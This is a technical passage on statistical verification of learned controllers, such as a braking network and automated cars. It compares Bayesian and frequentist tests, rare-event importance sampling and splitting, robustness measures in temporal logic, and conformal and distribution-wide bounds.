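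The proof is compatible with these figures because it also treats the component as random. Its error probability is an average over components whose p follows the prior. Under the uniform prior, components that miss the requirement mostly fall far short of it, and the average chance that such a component passes 239 runs is only 0.04%. A nearly finished braking network, however, probably has a p close to 0.99, and the chance of 239 straight passes falls to 0.1% only when p is about 0.97 or less. In effect, the test does have an indifference region, hidden from the user, whose width depends on the prior and on T.

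This bears on claims that Bayesian tests are faster and no less reliable. Zuliani, Platzer and Clarke promised faster verification "while retaining the same error bounds" in *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking with Application to Simulink/Stateflow Verification*, the 2010 version of their study. The abstract of the 2013 version omits the phrase. Jha and colleagues made a similar claim about frequentist error rates, meaning the long-run rates for a fixed p. To support it, they adjusted the indifference region of Wald's test until both tests accepted about equally often at each θ. The Bayesian test then usually needed fewer runs on three biological models. This is a fair comparison of the number of runs, and the Bayesian test can need fewer because Wald's test is optimal only at the edges of its indifference region. But the comparison does not show that a stated limit of 1/T holds for every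 p.

Reijsbergen, de Boer and colleagues (2014), in *On Hypothesis Testing for Statistical Model Checking*, judge a test by its worst case, when p equals θ. By that standard, both the Bayes-factor test and Wald's test err more often than stated when p is close to θ, although Wald's test, unlike the Bayes-factor test, lets the user choose how close.

A large Bayes factor can also coexist with a small posterior probability. Jha and colleagues tested whether a property of a yeast protein model held with probability at least 0.9999, and their algorithm accepted after 99 runs. The count corresponds to T = 100, a level the statistician Harold Jeffreys considered decisive. Under the uniform prior, the probability that p was at least 0.9999 had risen from 0.01% to about 1%. The odds had grown a hundredfold, but p was still very likely below 0.9999. The zero-failure rule would have required 29,956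 runs for 95% confidence.

Belzner and Gabor (2017), in *Bayesian Verification under Model Uncertainty*, test whether a robot's plan will keep it from hitting three or more obstacles in at least 90% of attempts. Their program stops when the posterior probability of its answer reaches 95%. Both kinds of error stayed within 5% in the reported simulations. But the robot's true chance of a failed move varied uniformly between simulations, as the prior assumed. The experiment therefore checked the average error rate with a prior that matched the simulations, and Belzner and Gabor suspect that the error limit may depend on the prior.

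### Who chooses the prior

The case for priors is strongest when runs are expensive and related evidence exists. If a manufacturer has tested five similar braking networks, a prior lets it use those results when it tests a sixth. The posterior also gives the probability that the network meets its requirement, which is what the manufacturer wants to know, and the engineer may compute it after every run without adjusting for the repeated checks. If the prior correctly describes the networks that the manufacturer develops, at least 95% of those accepted at a posterior probability of 95% will meet the requirement, whatever rule the engineer used to stop testing.

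Critics doubt that the old runs should count as evidence about the retrained network. The manufacturer has an interest in the result, and the Beta(201, 1) prior in the first table would save it 201 runs. If retraining has lowered p to just below 0.99, the new network still passes the remaining 98 runs 37% of the time, compared with 5% under the zero-failure rule. The engineer could count each old run as half a new one, which leaves 198 runs to do, but the test results can't show whether a half is the right weight. Even the uniform prior offers no long-run guarantee of 95% for each p if the engineer checks the posterior after every run. A network with p just below 0.99 then has a 7.6% chance of being accepted by run 472, about the same as with repeated Clopper–Pearson bounds.

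Zuliani and colleagues reply that the choice of prior is subjective but seldom matters, because simulation takes little time and enough runs will outweigh a moderately wrong prior. (No number of runs can correct a prior that gives the true value zero probability.) Das and Prabhakar (2022), in *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking for Multi-agent Systems using HyperPCTL\**, varied the prior in tests of simulated robots and found only a minor effect on verification time. Jha and colleagues also reported good results with a Beta(2, 2) prior that they called misleading, at least when p was well away from θ. But that prior equals a uniform prior plus one pass and one failure, so its influence would fade after relatively few runs. A prior strong enough to save hundreds of runs can distort the result far more, and people are most tempted to use one when each run takes several minutes.

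An engineer can use a prior to make the forecasts in a confidence sequence, and the guarantee still holds for every value of p. If the prior is wrong, the test takes longer, but its error rate stays within the limit.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood, Andrey Povyakalo, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others developed conservative Bayesian inference, a more cautious method for assessing critical software. They argue that an expert can perhaps defend one or two statements about a system but not a complete prior distribution. The method therefore takes only those statements and finds the prior consistent with them that gives the least favourable posterior.

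Suppose an expert on the braking network is willing to say only that p is at least 0.999 with probability w. The worst prior puts all of w at exactly 0.999, because better networks would be more likely to pass and so would gain more from a clean record. It puts the remaining 1 − w just below 0.99, where an unacceptable network has the best chance of going undetected. After n passes without a failure, therefore,

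P(p ≥ 0.99 | n passes) ≥ w × 0.999^n / (w × 0.999^n + (1 − w) × 0.99^n).

For this to reach 95%, the engineer needs 569 runs if w is 0.1, 326 if it is 0.5, and 83 if it is 0.9. Wald's test between 0.99 and 0.999 also needs 326 failure-free runs, because the worst prior when w is 0.5 puts equal weight on just two values.

The expert's belief must concern a stricter bound than the requirement itself. If the expert says only that p is at least 0.99 with probability one half, the worst prior puts half of the probability at 0.99 and half just below it. These values are too close for passing runs to distinguish, so the posterior stays at one half however many runs pass. The prior in the last row of the first table expresses the same belief and needs only 17 runs, so nearly all of its apparent evidence comes from the assumed shape of the distribution.

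In work published in 2019 and 2020, Zhao, Strigini and others applied the method to autonomous vehicles. They concluded that prior knowledge can greatly reduce the road testing needed if the design justifies strong expectations of safety beforehand, though some targets remain too demanding to verify in practice. The formula above, rewritten for deaths per mile, shows how the prior affects the mileage needed. American drivers cause roughly 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. With no prior, showing with 95% confidence that a vehicle does no worse takes about 275 million miles without a death. With a 90% prior belief that the vehicle's rate is at most a tenth of the human one, 76 million miles without a death are enough for a 95% posterior probability. With a 50% belief, the figure is 300 million, more than with no prior.

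If the expert has set no upper limit on p, the worst prior can put all of w on a perfect component. A single failure would then rule that component out, and the posterior probability that the requirement holds would drop to zero. The studies of autonomous vehicles therefore add the belief that the failure rate is not below some very small value.

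## Estimating failures too rare for plain simulation

A required probability of 0.99 allows the braking network to fail in one run in a hundred. If a failure could kill someone, the manufacturer may need a failure probability, 1 − p, below one in a million. The zero-failure rule requires about 3 million runs without a failure to show this with 95% confidence. At 50 seconds each, those runs would take almost five years on one machine or 42 hours on a thousand.

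Estimating such a small probability takes many more runs than bounding it. The relative standard error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of failures observed, so an error of 10% requires about 100 failures. If one run in a million fails, the engineer needs about 100 million runs, or 58 days on the thousand machines. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the general rule that estimating a failure probability of 10⁻ʳ takes 10ʳ⁺² runs.

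Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, made the same kind of calculation for road tests of a hypothetical fleet of 100 automated cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. It would take 12.5 years without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that the fleet was no deadlier than American drivers. Estimating its death rate to within 20% would take about 400 years. If the fleet was 20% safer than human drivers, it would take 225 years to have an even chance of showing that it was safer. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't establish safety through test driving alone.

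Simulation is faster than driving, but 100 million runs are still too many for most projects. Importance sampling and importance splitting need fewer runs because they make failures more frequent in the test and then correct the estimate.

### Importance sampling

Suppose the braking network misjudges the distance whenever a low sun shines behind a white lorry. The low sun and the white lorry each occur independently in one run out of a thousand, so one run in a million fails. The engineer can instead draw each condition with probability one half. A quarter of the runs then fail, and each failing run has the importance weight (0.001/0.5)² = 4 × 10⁻⁶, by the same rule that adapted old runs to a rainier city. The weighted failure rate is 0.25 × 4 × 10⁻⁶, which equals the original one in a million. The engineer needs only 300 runs for a relative standard error of 10%.

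The engineer samples from a distribution called the proposal. An ideal proposal would produce only failing runs, in proportion to their original probabilities, and a single run would then give the exact failure probability. Corso and colleagues point out that nobody can construct this proposal, because doing so requires already knowing that probability.

The cross-entropy method approximates the ideal proposal in steps:

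1. Simulate perhaps 1,000 runs and score each by how close it came to failing, for instance by its largest distance error.
2. Keep the worst tenth of the runs.
3. Fit the proposal to those runs, counting each by its importance weight.
4. Simulate new runs from the fitted proposal, and repeat until at least a tenth of them fail.
5. Fit the proposal once more, to the failing runs, and estimate the failure probability from fresh runs.

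For a condition that is either present or absent, such as low sun, step 3 sets the new probability to the condition's weighted share among the runs kept, Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where xᵢ is 1 if run i had the condition and 0 otherwise. This choice brings the proposal as close as possible to the ideal one, as measured by a quantity related to cross-entropy. *Cross-entropy optimisation of importance sampling parameters for statistical model checking* (2012) brought the method to statistical model checking.

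The method needs scores that show which runs are closer to failure. In the example, the first 1,000 runs will probably include one with a low sun and one with a white lorry, but none with both. The method can find the combination only if either condition alone noticeably increases the network's error.

### Importance splitting

Importance splitting leaves the original probabilities unchanged and restarts the runs that come closest to failing. The engineer defines levels of nearness to failure, saves the state of each run when it reaches a level, and starts new runs from the saved states. In the braking example, the levels could be errors of 1 m, 1.5 m and 2 m, where exceeding 2 m breaks the contract. The results might be:

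| Runs start from | Number of runs | Runs that reach the next level | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New situations | 1,000 | 120 exceed 1 m | 0.12 |
| States saved at 1 m | 1,000 | 80 exceed 1.5 m | 0.08 |
| States saved at 1.5 m | 1,000 | 50 exceed 2 m | 0.05 |

A run that exceeds 2 m has also exceeded 1.5 m and 1 m, so the failure probability is the product of the three shares:

0.12 × 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.00048.

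*Verification of interlocking systems using statistical model checking* (2016) splits rare properties of railway signalling into a chain of easier ones in this way.

The relative standard error in the example is about 19%. With 3,000 plain runs it would be 83%, because only one or two would fail. The advantage grows as failures become rarer. If the engineer could place six levels so that a tenth of the runs from each level reached the next, about 32,000 runs would estimate a probability of one in a million to within 10%. These figures assume that all states saved at a level are equally likely to lead to the next one. If a few states produce most of the successes, the error is larger.

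Splitting requires the simulator to save and restore its complete state, along with the monitor's. The simulation must also include some randomness after the restart, or every copy of a saved state will continue in the same way. The Scenic program for the braking car samples the braking delay near the beginning and samples nothing afterwards, so splitting would achieve little unless the engineer added later randomness, such as noise in the images or less predictable drivers.

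The levels also have to predict failure. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) finds that earlier algorithms for deriving the levels automatically are ineffective when a failure is rare because of the timing of events, and proposes an algorithm that takes the timers into account.

### Failures that the sampling misses

Suppose the network also misjudges motorcycles at tunnel exits, which causes four failures per million runs and raises the true failure probability to five in a million. An engineer who knows only about the sun and the lorry simulates 300 runs with the earlier proposal. The chance that any of them contains a tunnel failure is about 0.1%, so the engineer will almost certainly report one in a million, a fifth of the true value, with an apparent error of 10%.

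*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) warns that standard diagnostic checks may not reveal such an underestimate. The estimator is still unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is correct. If a tunnel failure occurs, its weight can be as high as 4, which would raise the estimate above 1%. These rare, very large overestimates balance the usual underestimates, but that doesn't help an engineer who runs the test only once.

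Learned components make this problem more likely, because a network can fail in several unrelated kinds of situation. The cross-entropy method then needs a proposal with several peaks. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) shows that the method covers too few failure regions if the family of proposals is too simple. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) notes that an improved version still requires the user to choose the number of peaks.

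A network can also fail without warning. Suppose its error stays at 0.3 m unless the sun and the lorry coincide, when it jumps to 5 m. The early runs of the cross-entropy method then provide no evidence that either condition matters. Splitting doesn't help either, because the only runs that reach the 1 m level have already failed.

No proposal saves runs for every possible network. If all test situations are divided into a million equally likely groups, any proposal gives at least one group no more than a millionth of the runs. If the network fails in exactly that group, the engineer needs about 3 million runs for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure, as many as with plain simulation. Any saving therefore depends on an assumption about where the failures are.

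Arief and colleagues explicitly assume that if a situation causes a failure, every situation at least as severe in all respects does too. Their method trains a classifier on simulated examples to mark a region that, under this assumption, is guaranteed to contain all the failures. Importance sampling then estimates the probability of this region, which is an upper limit on the failure probability. If the classifier is poor, the limit is higher than necessary but still valid. The assumption is plausible for the speed of a car that cuts in or the size of the gap it leaves, but lorry colours and sun angles have no obvious scale of severity.

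### Stress testing finds failures without measuring their probability

Adaptive stress testing is a search for the most likely way in which a system can fail. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describes its use on an aircraft collision-avoidance system. A reinforcement-learning agent controls the random disturbances in the simulation and learns to cause failures with disturbances that are as probable as possible. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) writes the problem as

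maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ) subject to sₜ ∈ E,

where the s are states, the a are the agent's actions, and E is the set of failure states.

The solution is one failing run and its probability, but the failure probability is the sum of the probabilities of all failing runs. A thousand moderately unlikely failures can together contribute more to that sum than the most likely one. As with any guided search, the share of failures among the agent's runs does not estimate the failure probability either.

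Warner, Eddy and colleagues tested the driving software of a commercial lorry in this way in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A car cut in front of the lorry while random errors distorted the lorry's perception of the car's position. The lorry had no collisions in 2,000 plain simulations, whereas a simple textbook driver model crashed in 40% of its plain simulations. After training, the stress-testing agent caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs, but these collisions all followed a similar pattern, a problem that Warner and colleagues call mode collapse.

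They also trained a diffusion model, a kind of generative network, to produce sequences of perception errors that lead to collisions. Its sequences caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but the collisions were more varied and involved much more probable errors. In four of the nine, the lorry would have had to brake harder than it physically could.

Only the 2,000 plain runs are evidence of how often the lorry would crash under the assumed perception errors. They put the collision probability below 0.15% with 95% confidence. The failures the search found could still help estimate this probability. Corso and colleagues note that importance sampling needs many example failures to learn a good proposal, and that any search method can supply them.

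### Accelerated testing of automated driving

In 2023 Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and others published a method in *Nature* that makes the traffic around the car being tested more dangerous. According to *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), by the University of Michigan's test centre Mcity, they trained virtual drivers on only the safety-critical moments in driving data. A real automated car then drove on test tracks among these virtual vehicles. Mcity reports that the method cut test miles by 99.99%, a factor of 10,000.

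*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of the method. At each time step, the program considers every manoeuvre the surrounding vehicles could make. For each one, it multiplies the probability of the manoeuvre in ordinary traffic by the chance that it would cause a crash with the tested car. The vehicle with the highest total then makes its dangerous manoeuvres more often, while the others drive normally. The weight of a run is the product of the probability ratios over all its steps.

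Because the tested car's reactions are unknown, the program calculates the chance of a crash as if a human were driving it. The proposal therefore concentrates on situations that are dangerous for human drivers. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. If a network fails in situations that a human driver would find easy, the method samples those failures no more often than plain simulation would.

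In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving program, in simulated city traffic. They estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers in Michigan. The test also exposed a fault that made the car stop unexpectedly at some roundabouts, and the developers then fixed it.

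However, a crash every 330 miles is frequent enough to measure by plain simulation. About 33,000 simulated miles would have contained 100 crashes and given the rate to within 10%. For a car as safe as a human driver, the same precision would take about 33 million miles. The result for Autoware does not show how accurate the method would be for such a car. Liu and colleagues claim that their estimates are unbiased, but a single unbiased estimate can still be far from the true value, as the tunnel example shows.

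### Bounds for a finite number of runs

Other recent methods also produce estimates without a bound. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) presents an adaptive form of importance sampling for systems with several failure regions. It reports low average errors for failure probabilities between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁵, but only on numerical examples. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) uses a simplified model of the system to guide sampling. For systems with random outputs, its estimate is certain to be correct only in the limit of infinitely many runs.

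Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, do prove a bound for a finite number of runs. They draw a share m of the runs from a region where earlier simulations suggest that failures are common, and the rest from the original distribution. No weight can then exceed W = 1/(1 − m), which prevents the huge weights that make other estimates erratic. With confidence 1 − α,

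failure probability ≤ Z + √(2V ln(2/α) / N) + 7W ln(2/α) / (3(N − 1)),

where N is the number of runs, Z is the weighted failure rate, and V is the sample variance of the weighted results.

Dietrich and colleagues tried the bound on a simulated drone that had to stay within a range of heights. With a million runs and a permitted error of one in a million, they obtained an upper bound of 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 from plain simulation and the exact binomial method. The true value was about 0.0137. Their region missed some failures, but the bound does not require the region to contain them all, because runs from the original distribution can still reach the others.

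A failure probability above 1% is not rare either, and the bound requires many more runs for smaller ones. To show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below one in a million, the last term alone requires 8.6 million × W runs, even if none fails. With the drone's setting of m = 0.15, that is about 10 million runs, more than three times what the zero-failure rule needs. A sharper inequality could lower the figure, but not below about 3 million unless the engineer assumes something about where the network fails.

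## Measuring by how much a run passes or fails

A run in which the braking network's error never exceeds 0.3 m and a run in which it reaches 1.99 m each count as one pass, even though the simulator has recorded the difference. A robustness value keeps that difference. It is a number that is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if the run violates it, and its size shows by how much.

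### Signal temporal logic

Engineers usually compute robustness values for formulas in signal temporal logic, a temporal logic for quantities that change over time, such as speeds and distances. Its simplest formulas compare a quantity with a number, as in "error < 2". Larger formulas combine these with "not", "and" and "until", and can set time limits. Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, use the standard recursive definition, where ρ(φ, t) is the robustness of the formula φ at time t:

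- ρ(f ≥ c, t) = f(t) − c
- ρ(not φ, t) = −ρ(φ, t)
- ρ(φ and ψ, t) = min(ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t))
- ρ(φ until ψ, t) = the maximum, over all permitted times t′, of min(ρ(ψ, t′), the lowest value of ρ(φ) before t′)

The other operators follow from these. "Or" takes the maximum of two values, "always" takes the minimum over time, and "eventually" takes the maximum over time.

For a run of the braking car with only five steps, the calculation fits in a small table:

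| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance error (m) | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 − error (m) | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

The robustness of "always, distance error below 2 m" is the smallest value in the last row, 0.4 m. If the error at step 3 had been 2.3 m, the robustness would have been −0.3 m and the run would have failed. The robustness of "eventually, distance error below 2 m" is the largest value, 1.6 m. A run with a robustness of exactly zero may have passed or failed, so the monitor still needs a true-or-false check for that case.

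The 0.4 m is also a tolerance, because the run would still pass if all five errors grew by any amount less than that. For more complicated formulas, the recursion can understate this tolerance but never overstates it, according to Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues (2022) in *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications*. The tolerance matters because no simulator is exact. Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) argue in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* that runs that pass by a wide margin are much less likely to fail under noise or other disturbances.

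### Units and vacuous passes

The full contract of the braking network, A ⇒ G, means "not A, or G", so its robustness is max(−ρ(A), ρ(G)). Suppose the lowest visibility in the five-step run is 150 m, which is 50 m above the limit. The contract's robustness is then max(−50, 0.4) = 0.4. If fog reduces visibility to 60 m, the robustness becomes max(40, 0.4) = 40. The run passes vacuously, with a score twenty times the maximum of 2 for a run in clear weather.

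The 40 comes from measuring visibility in metres. In kilometres it would be 0.04, and the foggy run would score 0.4 again. Changing units never changes the sign of a robustness value, so p stays the same, but an average over runs can change a lot. An engineer can avoid the problem by computing the robustness of the guarantee alone, in runs where the assumption holds. If the guarantee itself combines several quantities, someone still has to decide how many metres of distance error are as serious as one metre per second of speed error.

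### A better average with more failures

Even with a single unit, average robustness can rise while p falls. Suppose one version of the network has a robustness of 0.3 m in every run, and a new version has 1 m in 95% of runs and −0.5 m in the rest. The average rises from 0.3 m to 0.925 m, and p falls from 1 to 0.95.

Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues observed something similar in the CARLA driving simulator. They trained four neural networks to steer a car and simulated 1,000 runs of each through a double left turn, with random starting positions and steering noise. One rule required the car to stay within 2.25 m of its planned path. The two best networks learned from an expert controller. One imitated its steering directly, and the other used its driving to learn a barrier function, which separates safe states from unsafe ones.

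| | Imitation | Barrier function |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that passed | 97.5% | 86.3% |
| Mean robustness | 0.43 m | 0.56 m |
| 99% confidence interval for the mean | 0.25 to 0.61 m | 0.38 to 0.74 m |

The barrier-function network had a better average than the imitation network but failed more than five times as often. The intervals for the averages overlap, so that difference may be due to chance, but the difference in pass rates is far too large for that. The barrier-function network failed only near the start of runs. When the rule applied only after the first ten seconds, it passed every run, while the imitation network still passed only 97.5%.

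### Quantiles and tail averages

An engineer can judge a component by its bad runs using a quantile of the robustness values. The 5% quantile is the value that 95% of runs meet or exceed. Risk analysts call this quantile the value-at-risk, usually with the sign reversed. The conditional value-at-risk is the average robustness over the worst runs, for example the worst 5%, so it also reflects how bad those runs are.

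These measures can separate two versions that both pass every run. Another rule in the CARLA study required the car to turn back towards its path within two seconds whenever it was more than 1.25 m off. Both networks passed all 1,000 runs. For the share of runs in the first column, Lindemann and colleagues report these lower limits on robustness:

| Share of runs | Imitation | Barrier function |
|---|---|---|
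| 90% | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| 95% | 0.13 | 0.32 |

The imitation network does better in most runs, but its worst runs come closer to failure. However, the rule compares a distance in metres with an angle in radians, so expressing the angle in degrees would change the values and could change the ranking.

The last row also cannot come from the paper's formula. At 99% confidence with 1,000 runs, it adds 5.1 percentage points to the required share, so a limit for 95% of runs would have to hold in 100.1% of the sample. The published values are probably those of the worst run observed. If so, they support a stronger claim than the one in the table: with 99% confidence, at least 99.5% of runs do as well as the worst of 1,000. This follows from the same arithmetic as the zero-failure rule.

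An engineer who wants a safety margin can also write it into the test. For a margin of 0.5 m, the engineer counts the runs with a robustness of at least 0.5 m and applies the Clopper–Pearson bound to that count. The engineer must choose the margin before seeing the results.

### A band around the whole distribution

If the engineer wants to choose the margin afterwards, the bound has to hold for every margin at once. Let F(x) be the probability that a run's robustness is at most x, and F̂(x) the share of simulated runs for which it is. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality states that, with probability at least 1 − α,

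|F̂(x) − F(x)| ≤ √(ln(2/α) / (2n)) for every x.

The right-hand side equals the half-width that Okamoto's formula gives for a single probability, so the band extends that bound from one threshold to all thresholds without requiring more runs.

The band is just as loose near the ends of the distribution. With 1,000 runs at 95% confidence, its half-width is √(ln 40 / 2,000) = 0.043. If no run fails, the band gives a lower bound on p of only 0.957, whereas the count of passes gives 0.997. So if the engineer uses this band, recording how well each run passed does not help to show that p is at least θ.

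In return, one band gives bounds on any number of quantiles and averages, and they all share the same 5% chance of error. In their 2025 paper, Budde and colleagues added such bounds for quantiles and conditional value-at-risk to their tool, modes. They tried it on conventional probabilistic models without learned components. One was a coupon-collecting model with 17 billion states, where they studied the number of draws:

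| Runs | 30% quantile | Average of the lowest 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 to 11 | 4.56 to 10.14 |
| 1,000 | 10 to 11 | 7.28 to 9.21 |

Averages over the tail are harder to bound than quantiles because the band allows for some runs worse than any observed. With a sample of 1,000 runs, it allows up to 4.3% of all possible runs to have the lowest possible value. Suppose the engineer treats every robustness below −2 m as −2 m, and the seven worst observed runs of the braking network average +0.2 m. The band's lower bound on the average of the worst 5% is about −1.7 m, because 86% of that tail could consist of unseen runs at −2 m. Without a lower limit on the values, the band gives no lower bound on the average. For one of the three models that Budde and colleagues tested, modes could not find such a limit and gave no interval for the tail average.

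Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues used a different inequality for tail averages, with a similar result. In the test with the 2.25 m limit, they restricted robustness to values between −1.25 and 2.25 m. Their interval for the average of the imitation network's worst 15% of runs was −1.44 to 2.35 m, which covers every possible value and so gives no information. They describe the estimate as very conservative and say it needs more data.

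### Conformal prediction of the next run

Conformal prediction uses the sorted robustness values to make a statement about the next run. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, survey its use for systems with learned components. The engineer first simulates K calibration runs and gives each a score that is higher for worse runs, such as the robustness with its sign reversed. The limit is the score at position

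⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

in ascending order, where the brackets mean rounding up. The next run's score exceeds this limit with probability at most δ.

The proof relies only on symmetry. If the calibration runs and the next run are independent draws from the same distribution, the next run is equally likely to take any of the K + 1 places in the ranking. With 1,000 calibration runs and δ = 5%, the limit is the 50th lowest robustness. The next run's robustness falls below this limit with probability 50/1,001, or just under 5%, if ties are negligible.

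This probability refers to the calibration runs and the next run together. If the engineer repeated the exercise many times, each time with new calibration runs and one new test run, the test run would reach the limit in at least 95% of the repetitions. For a particular set of calibration runs, the probability may be lower.

The difference is large when there are few runs. With 99 calibration runs, the next run is at least as robust as the worst of them with probability 99%. But in 37% of such campaigns (0.99 to the power of 99), fewer than 99% of future runs reach that worst value. An engineer who reported "p is at least 0.99" whenever 99 runs passed would therefore have only 63% confidence in that claim. Reaching 95% confidence under the zero-failure rule takes 299 runs.

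The table compares three ways of finding a robustness value that 95% of runs reach, each from the same 1,000 runs.

| Method | Limit | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction | 50th lowest value | The next run reaches the limit with 95% probability, averaged over possible calibration sets |
| Clopper–Pearson calculation for this quantile | 39th lowest value | With 95% confidence, at least 95% of runs reach the limit |
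| Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz band | 8th lowest value | The same, with equally valid limits for all other shares of runs |

In almost half of all calibration sets, fewer than 95% of future runs reach the 50th lowest value. Conformal prediction suits a monitor that forecasts the next run. A manufacturer who must show that p is at least θ needs a confidence bound, which some extensions of conformal prediction also provide.

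### Tests on learned controllers

Some of the first statistical tests of learned controllers only counted passes. Zarei, Wang and Pajic (2020) used Clopper–Pearson bounds and tested systems including the mountain car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must gain momentum to climb a hill.

In the same year, Fan and colleagues combined robustness values with conformal prediction. They trained a simple model to predict a run's robustness from its starting conditions, then used conformal prediction on separate runs to bound the prediction error by d. If the lowest prediction for a region of starting conditions was greater than d, they labelled the region safe at the 95% level. If the result for a region was inconclusive, they split the region and tried again.

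One system was a lane-keeping network trained by reinforcement learning, which the method tested with 100 simulations per region. One rule required the car's heading error to stay within 0.4 for 15 seconds, and the method labelled all starting conditions safe. Another required the sideways deviation to stay below 0.025 from the second second onwards, and the method labelled 77.2% of starting conditions safe and 22.0% unsafe, leaving 0.8% undecided.

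Fan and colleagues claim that their method can give the required guarantee with any number of samples, because fewer samples only widen the interval. At the 95% level, however, the interval becomes infinite with fewer than 19 calibration runs. In tests with a diabetes simulator, they used ten simulations per region, of which their algorithm reserves five for calibration. The formula then requires the sixth-smallest of five errors, which does not exist. They nevertheless labelled all conditions safe at the 95% level for a patient who eats five meals a day, although violations occurred in 6.6% of those conditions in their own reference simulations.

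*Generalizable Optimal Control with Transformers* (2026) reports a newer test that uses both a score and a count. The test was run on a controller based on a transformer, the type of neural network used in most language models. The score is called the relative excess, and lower values are better. For each system, calibration runs set a limit on this score, and validation runs then showed how often the controller exceeded it. The table gives four of the systems the controller was trained on.

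| System | Limit | Worst run | Runs above the limit | Upper bound on their probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pendulum | 0.020 | 0.056 | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Two-link arm | 0.0036 | 0.0045 | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| Spring and damper | 0.0033 | 0.010 | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| SCARA industrial robot | 0.0426 | 0.0431 | 0.1% | 0.5% |

The upper bounds match what Clopper–Pearson gives at 95% confidence for 1,000 runs per system. Unlike the counts, the scores measure by how much a run passes or fails. The pendulum and the SCARA robot both exceeded their limits very rarely, but the pendulum's worst run reached almost three times its limit, while the robot's exceeded its limit by only about 1%.

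The limits come from the controller's own earlier runs, so a low violation rate shows that the controller behaves consistently, but not that it behaves well enough for a particular use. The braking network's 2 m limit comes from the contract instead, so a network whose error was always 3 m would fail every run despite being consistent.

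## Mapping the probability across operating conditions

A network can satisfy its contract in 99% of all runs and still break it often in particular conditions. Suppose 2% of the braking car's runs take place in heavy rain at night, with visibility still above the contract's limit. If the network keeps its contract in 60% of those runs and in 99.9% of all others, then

p = 0.98 × 0.999 + 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.991.

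The manufacturer accepts this network at θ = 0.99, although it fails in four out of ten runs on wet nights.

To find such conditions, the engineer can estimate the satisfaction function p(x), the probability that a run under conditions x satisfies the contract. For example, x might be the rain in millimetres per hour, the light level and the car's starting speed. Everything else, such as when the vehicle ahead brakes, still varies at random. The overall p is the average of p(x), weighted by how often each condition occurs. Since p(x) does not depend on those frequencies, a map of it remains valid in a rainier city.

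The map should cover the system's operational design domain. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) defines this as the conditions in which the system has to work properly, including weather, time of day and type of road.

### A separate bound in every cell

The plainest map is a grid. With ten levels of rain and ten of light, the engineer has 100 cells and can test each one separately. For all 100 bounds to be correct together with 95% confidence, each may have a chance of error of at most 0.05%. The zero-failure rule then requires

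ln 0.0005 / ln 0.99, or 757 runs per cell.

That makes 75,700 runs, which take 44 days on one machine at 50 seconds each. Adding ten levels of speed raises the total to 986,000 runs, which take about a year and a half.

The grid gives sound bounds, but even a very good network would fail the test in many cells. If p(x) were 0.999 everywhere, about 53 of the 100 cells would each have at least one failure in 757 runs. Each bound also covers only the average over its cell, so a cell can pass even if the network always fails in a small part of it.

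Much of the effort arises because the engineer treats neighbouring cells as unrelated. If the network does well at 4 and 6 millimetres of rain, it probably does well at 5.

### Smoothed model checking

Bortolussi, Milios and Sanguinetti (2014), in *Smoothed Model Checking for Uncertain Continuous Time Markov Chains*, introduced the satisfaction function and a method that uses this similarity between neighbours. The method relies on a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over whole functions. For the braking car, it would work as follows:

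1. The engineer picks perhaps 100 combinations of rain and light and simulates ten runs at each.
2. To keep every estimate between 0 and 1, the method writes p(x) = Φ(g(x)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and g(x) can be any number.
3. The prior for g is a Gaussian process, in which the values at any set of points have a joint normal distribution. The covariance of two values is k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−(x − x′)² / λ²), where σ sets how much g varies and λ, the length scale, sets how quickly it changes.
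4. Bayes' theorem combines this prior with the binomial probability of the passes counted at each point. The result has no exact formula, so an algorithm called expectation propagation approximates it by another Gaussian process.
5. The engineer can then read off an estimate of p(x) and a 95% band at any x, including conditions that no run has covered.

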